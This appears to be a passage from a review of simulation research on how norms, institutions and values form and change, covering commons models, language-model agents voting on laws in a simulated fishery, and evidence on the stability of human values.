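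Other models start with people who share a resource, such as a pasture, and have to agree on how to use it. Ghorbani and Bravo (2016) built a simple early version in *Managing the commons*. In *Simulating Dynamics of Institutions* (Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi, 2024), cooperation fell as wealth became more unequal. Groups that cooperated more had fewer cheats and non-voters, and set up their first institution later, perhaps because they needed one less. Shared resources lasted longer when members met often and relied less on punishment.

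Language-model agents also make rules. *SCARCE* (2026) reports that coding agents on long projects developed reciprocity, reputations and coalitions without receiving rules for doing so. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had groups of five agents fish in a simulated lake for up to twelve rounds. The agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and they then experienced the results.

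When fish were plentiful, making laws raised the share of communities that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. The agents often proposed expelling a member but almost always voted it down.

Support for expelling an agent depended heavily on how the ballot presented the expulsion. In a controlled test, 8% of votes favoured a law that would expel a named agent immediately, while 55% favoured a version that delayed the expulsion until a later crisis. Nobody could therefore infer the agents' values from the laws they passed.

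When Rehm gave communities facing scarcity a shared reserve of 100 units, 27.5% of them lasted without starvation, and agents almost stopped proposing expulsions. The same models wrote different laws because they had more to share, so a change in norms doesn't show that values have changed.

### Whether values are stable enough to treat as fixed

Mercuur and colleagues treated values as the static component of behaviour in their ultimatum game. That choice has broad support in psychology. According to Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi and colleagues, psychologists agree that people's priorities settle around adolescence, though major events such as moving to another country can change them.

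Evidence on whether the COVID-19 pandemic changed people's values is mixed. Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi and colleagues cite studies in France and Poland which found that people gave more weight to security and conformity during the outbreak, and less to openness to change. An analysis of a large body of text found that values changed most at the start of the pandemic, with limited long-term effects. A survey study found that values were relatively stable, and the researchers interpreted the changes they did see as mainly an emotional reaction to institutions. These findings are compatible if a crisis shifts people's priorities only temporarily.

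A population's values can also change without any individual changing theirs. If newcomers with different values replace 2% of a population each year, about a third of its members will be new after 20 years. The sociologist Ronald Inglehart argued that societies have been moving from material concerns towards values such as social justice and the environment. Tomašev and colleagues cite his view that security or scarcity in people's formative years shapes their priorities, which would let a society's values change slowly as one generation replaces another.

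The dispute is partly about what counts as a new value. De Wildt and van de Poel object that the ten values in Schwartz's theory are universal and timeless, so only their relative importance can change. They regard sustainability, which became prominent in the 1980s, as a new value. But Schwartz's universalism already includes protecting nature, so sustainability could equally be described as an old value that gained a new meaning or became more important. De Wildt and van de Poel also note that Schwartz's theory arguably has much better empirical support than their own.

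The evidence on human adolescence does not apply to language-model agents. Atif and colleagues found that few such agents drifted after their first conversations, but the study covered only about six conversations per agent.

Whether a modeller can safely treat values as fixed depends on how long a period the simulation covers. In the laundry-room illustration, the norm reaches 0.38 after one step whether or not the tenants' values can change. After two steps, it is at 0.51 with fixed values and 0.49 with changing ones. In the long run, it settles at 0.80 with fixed values and 0.65 with changing ones.
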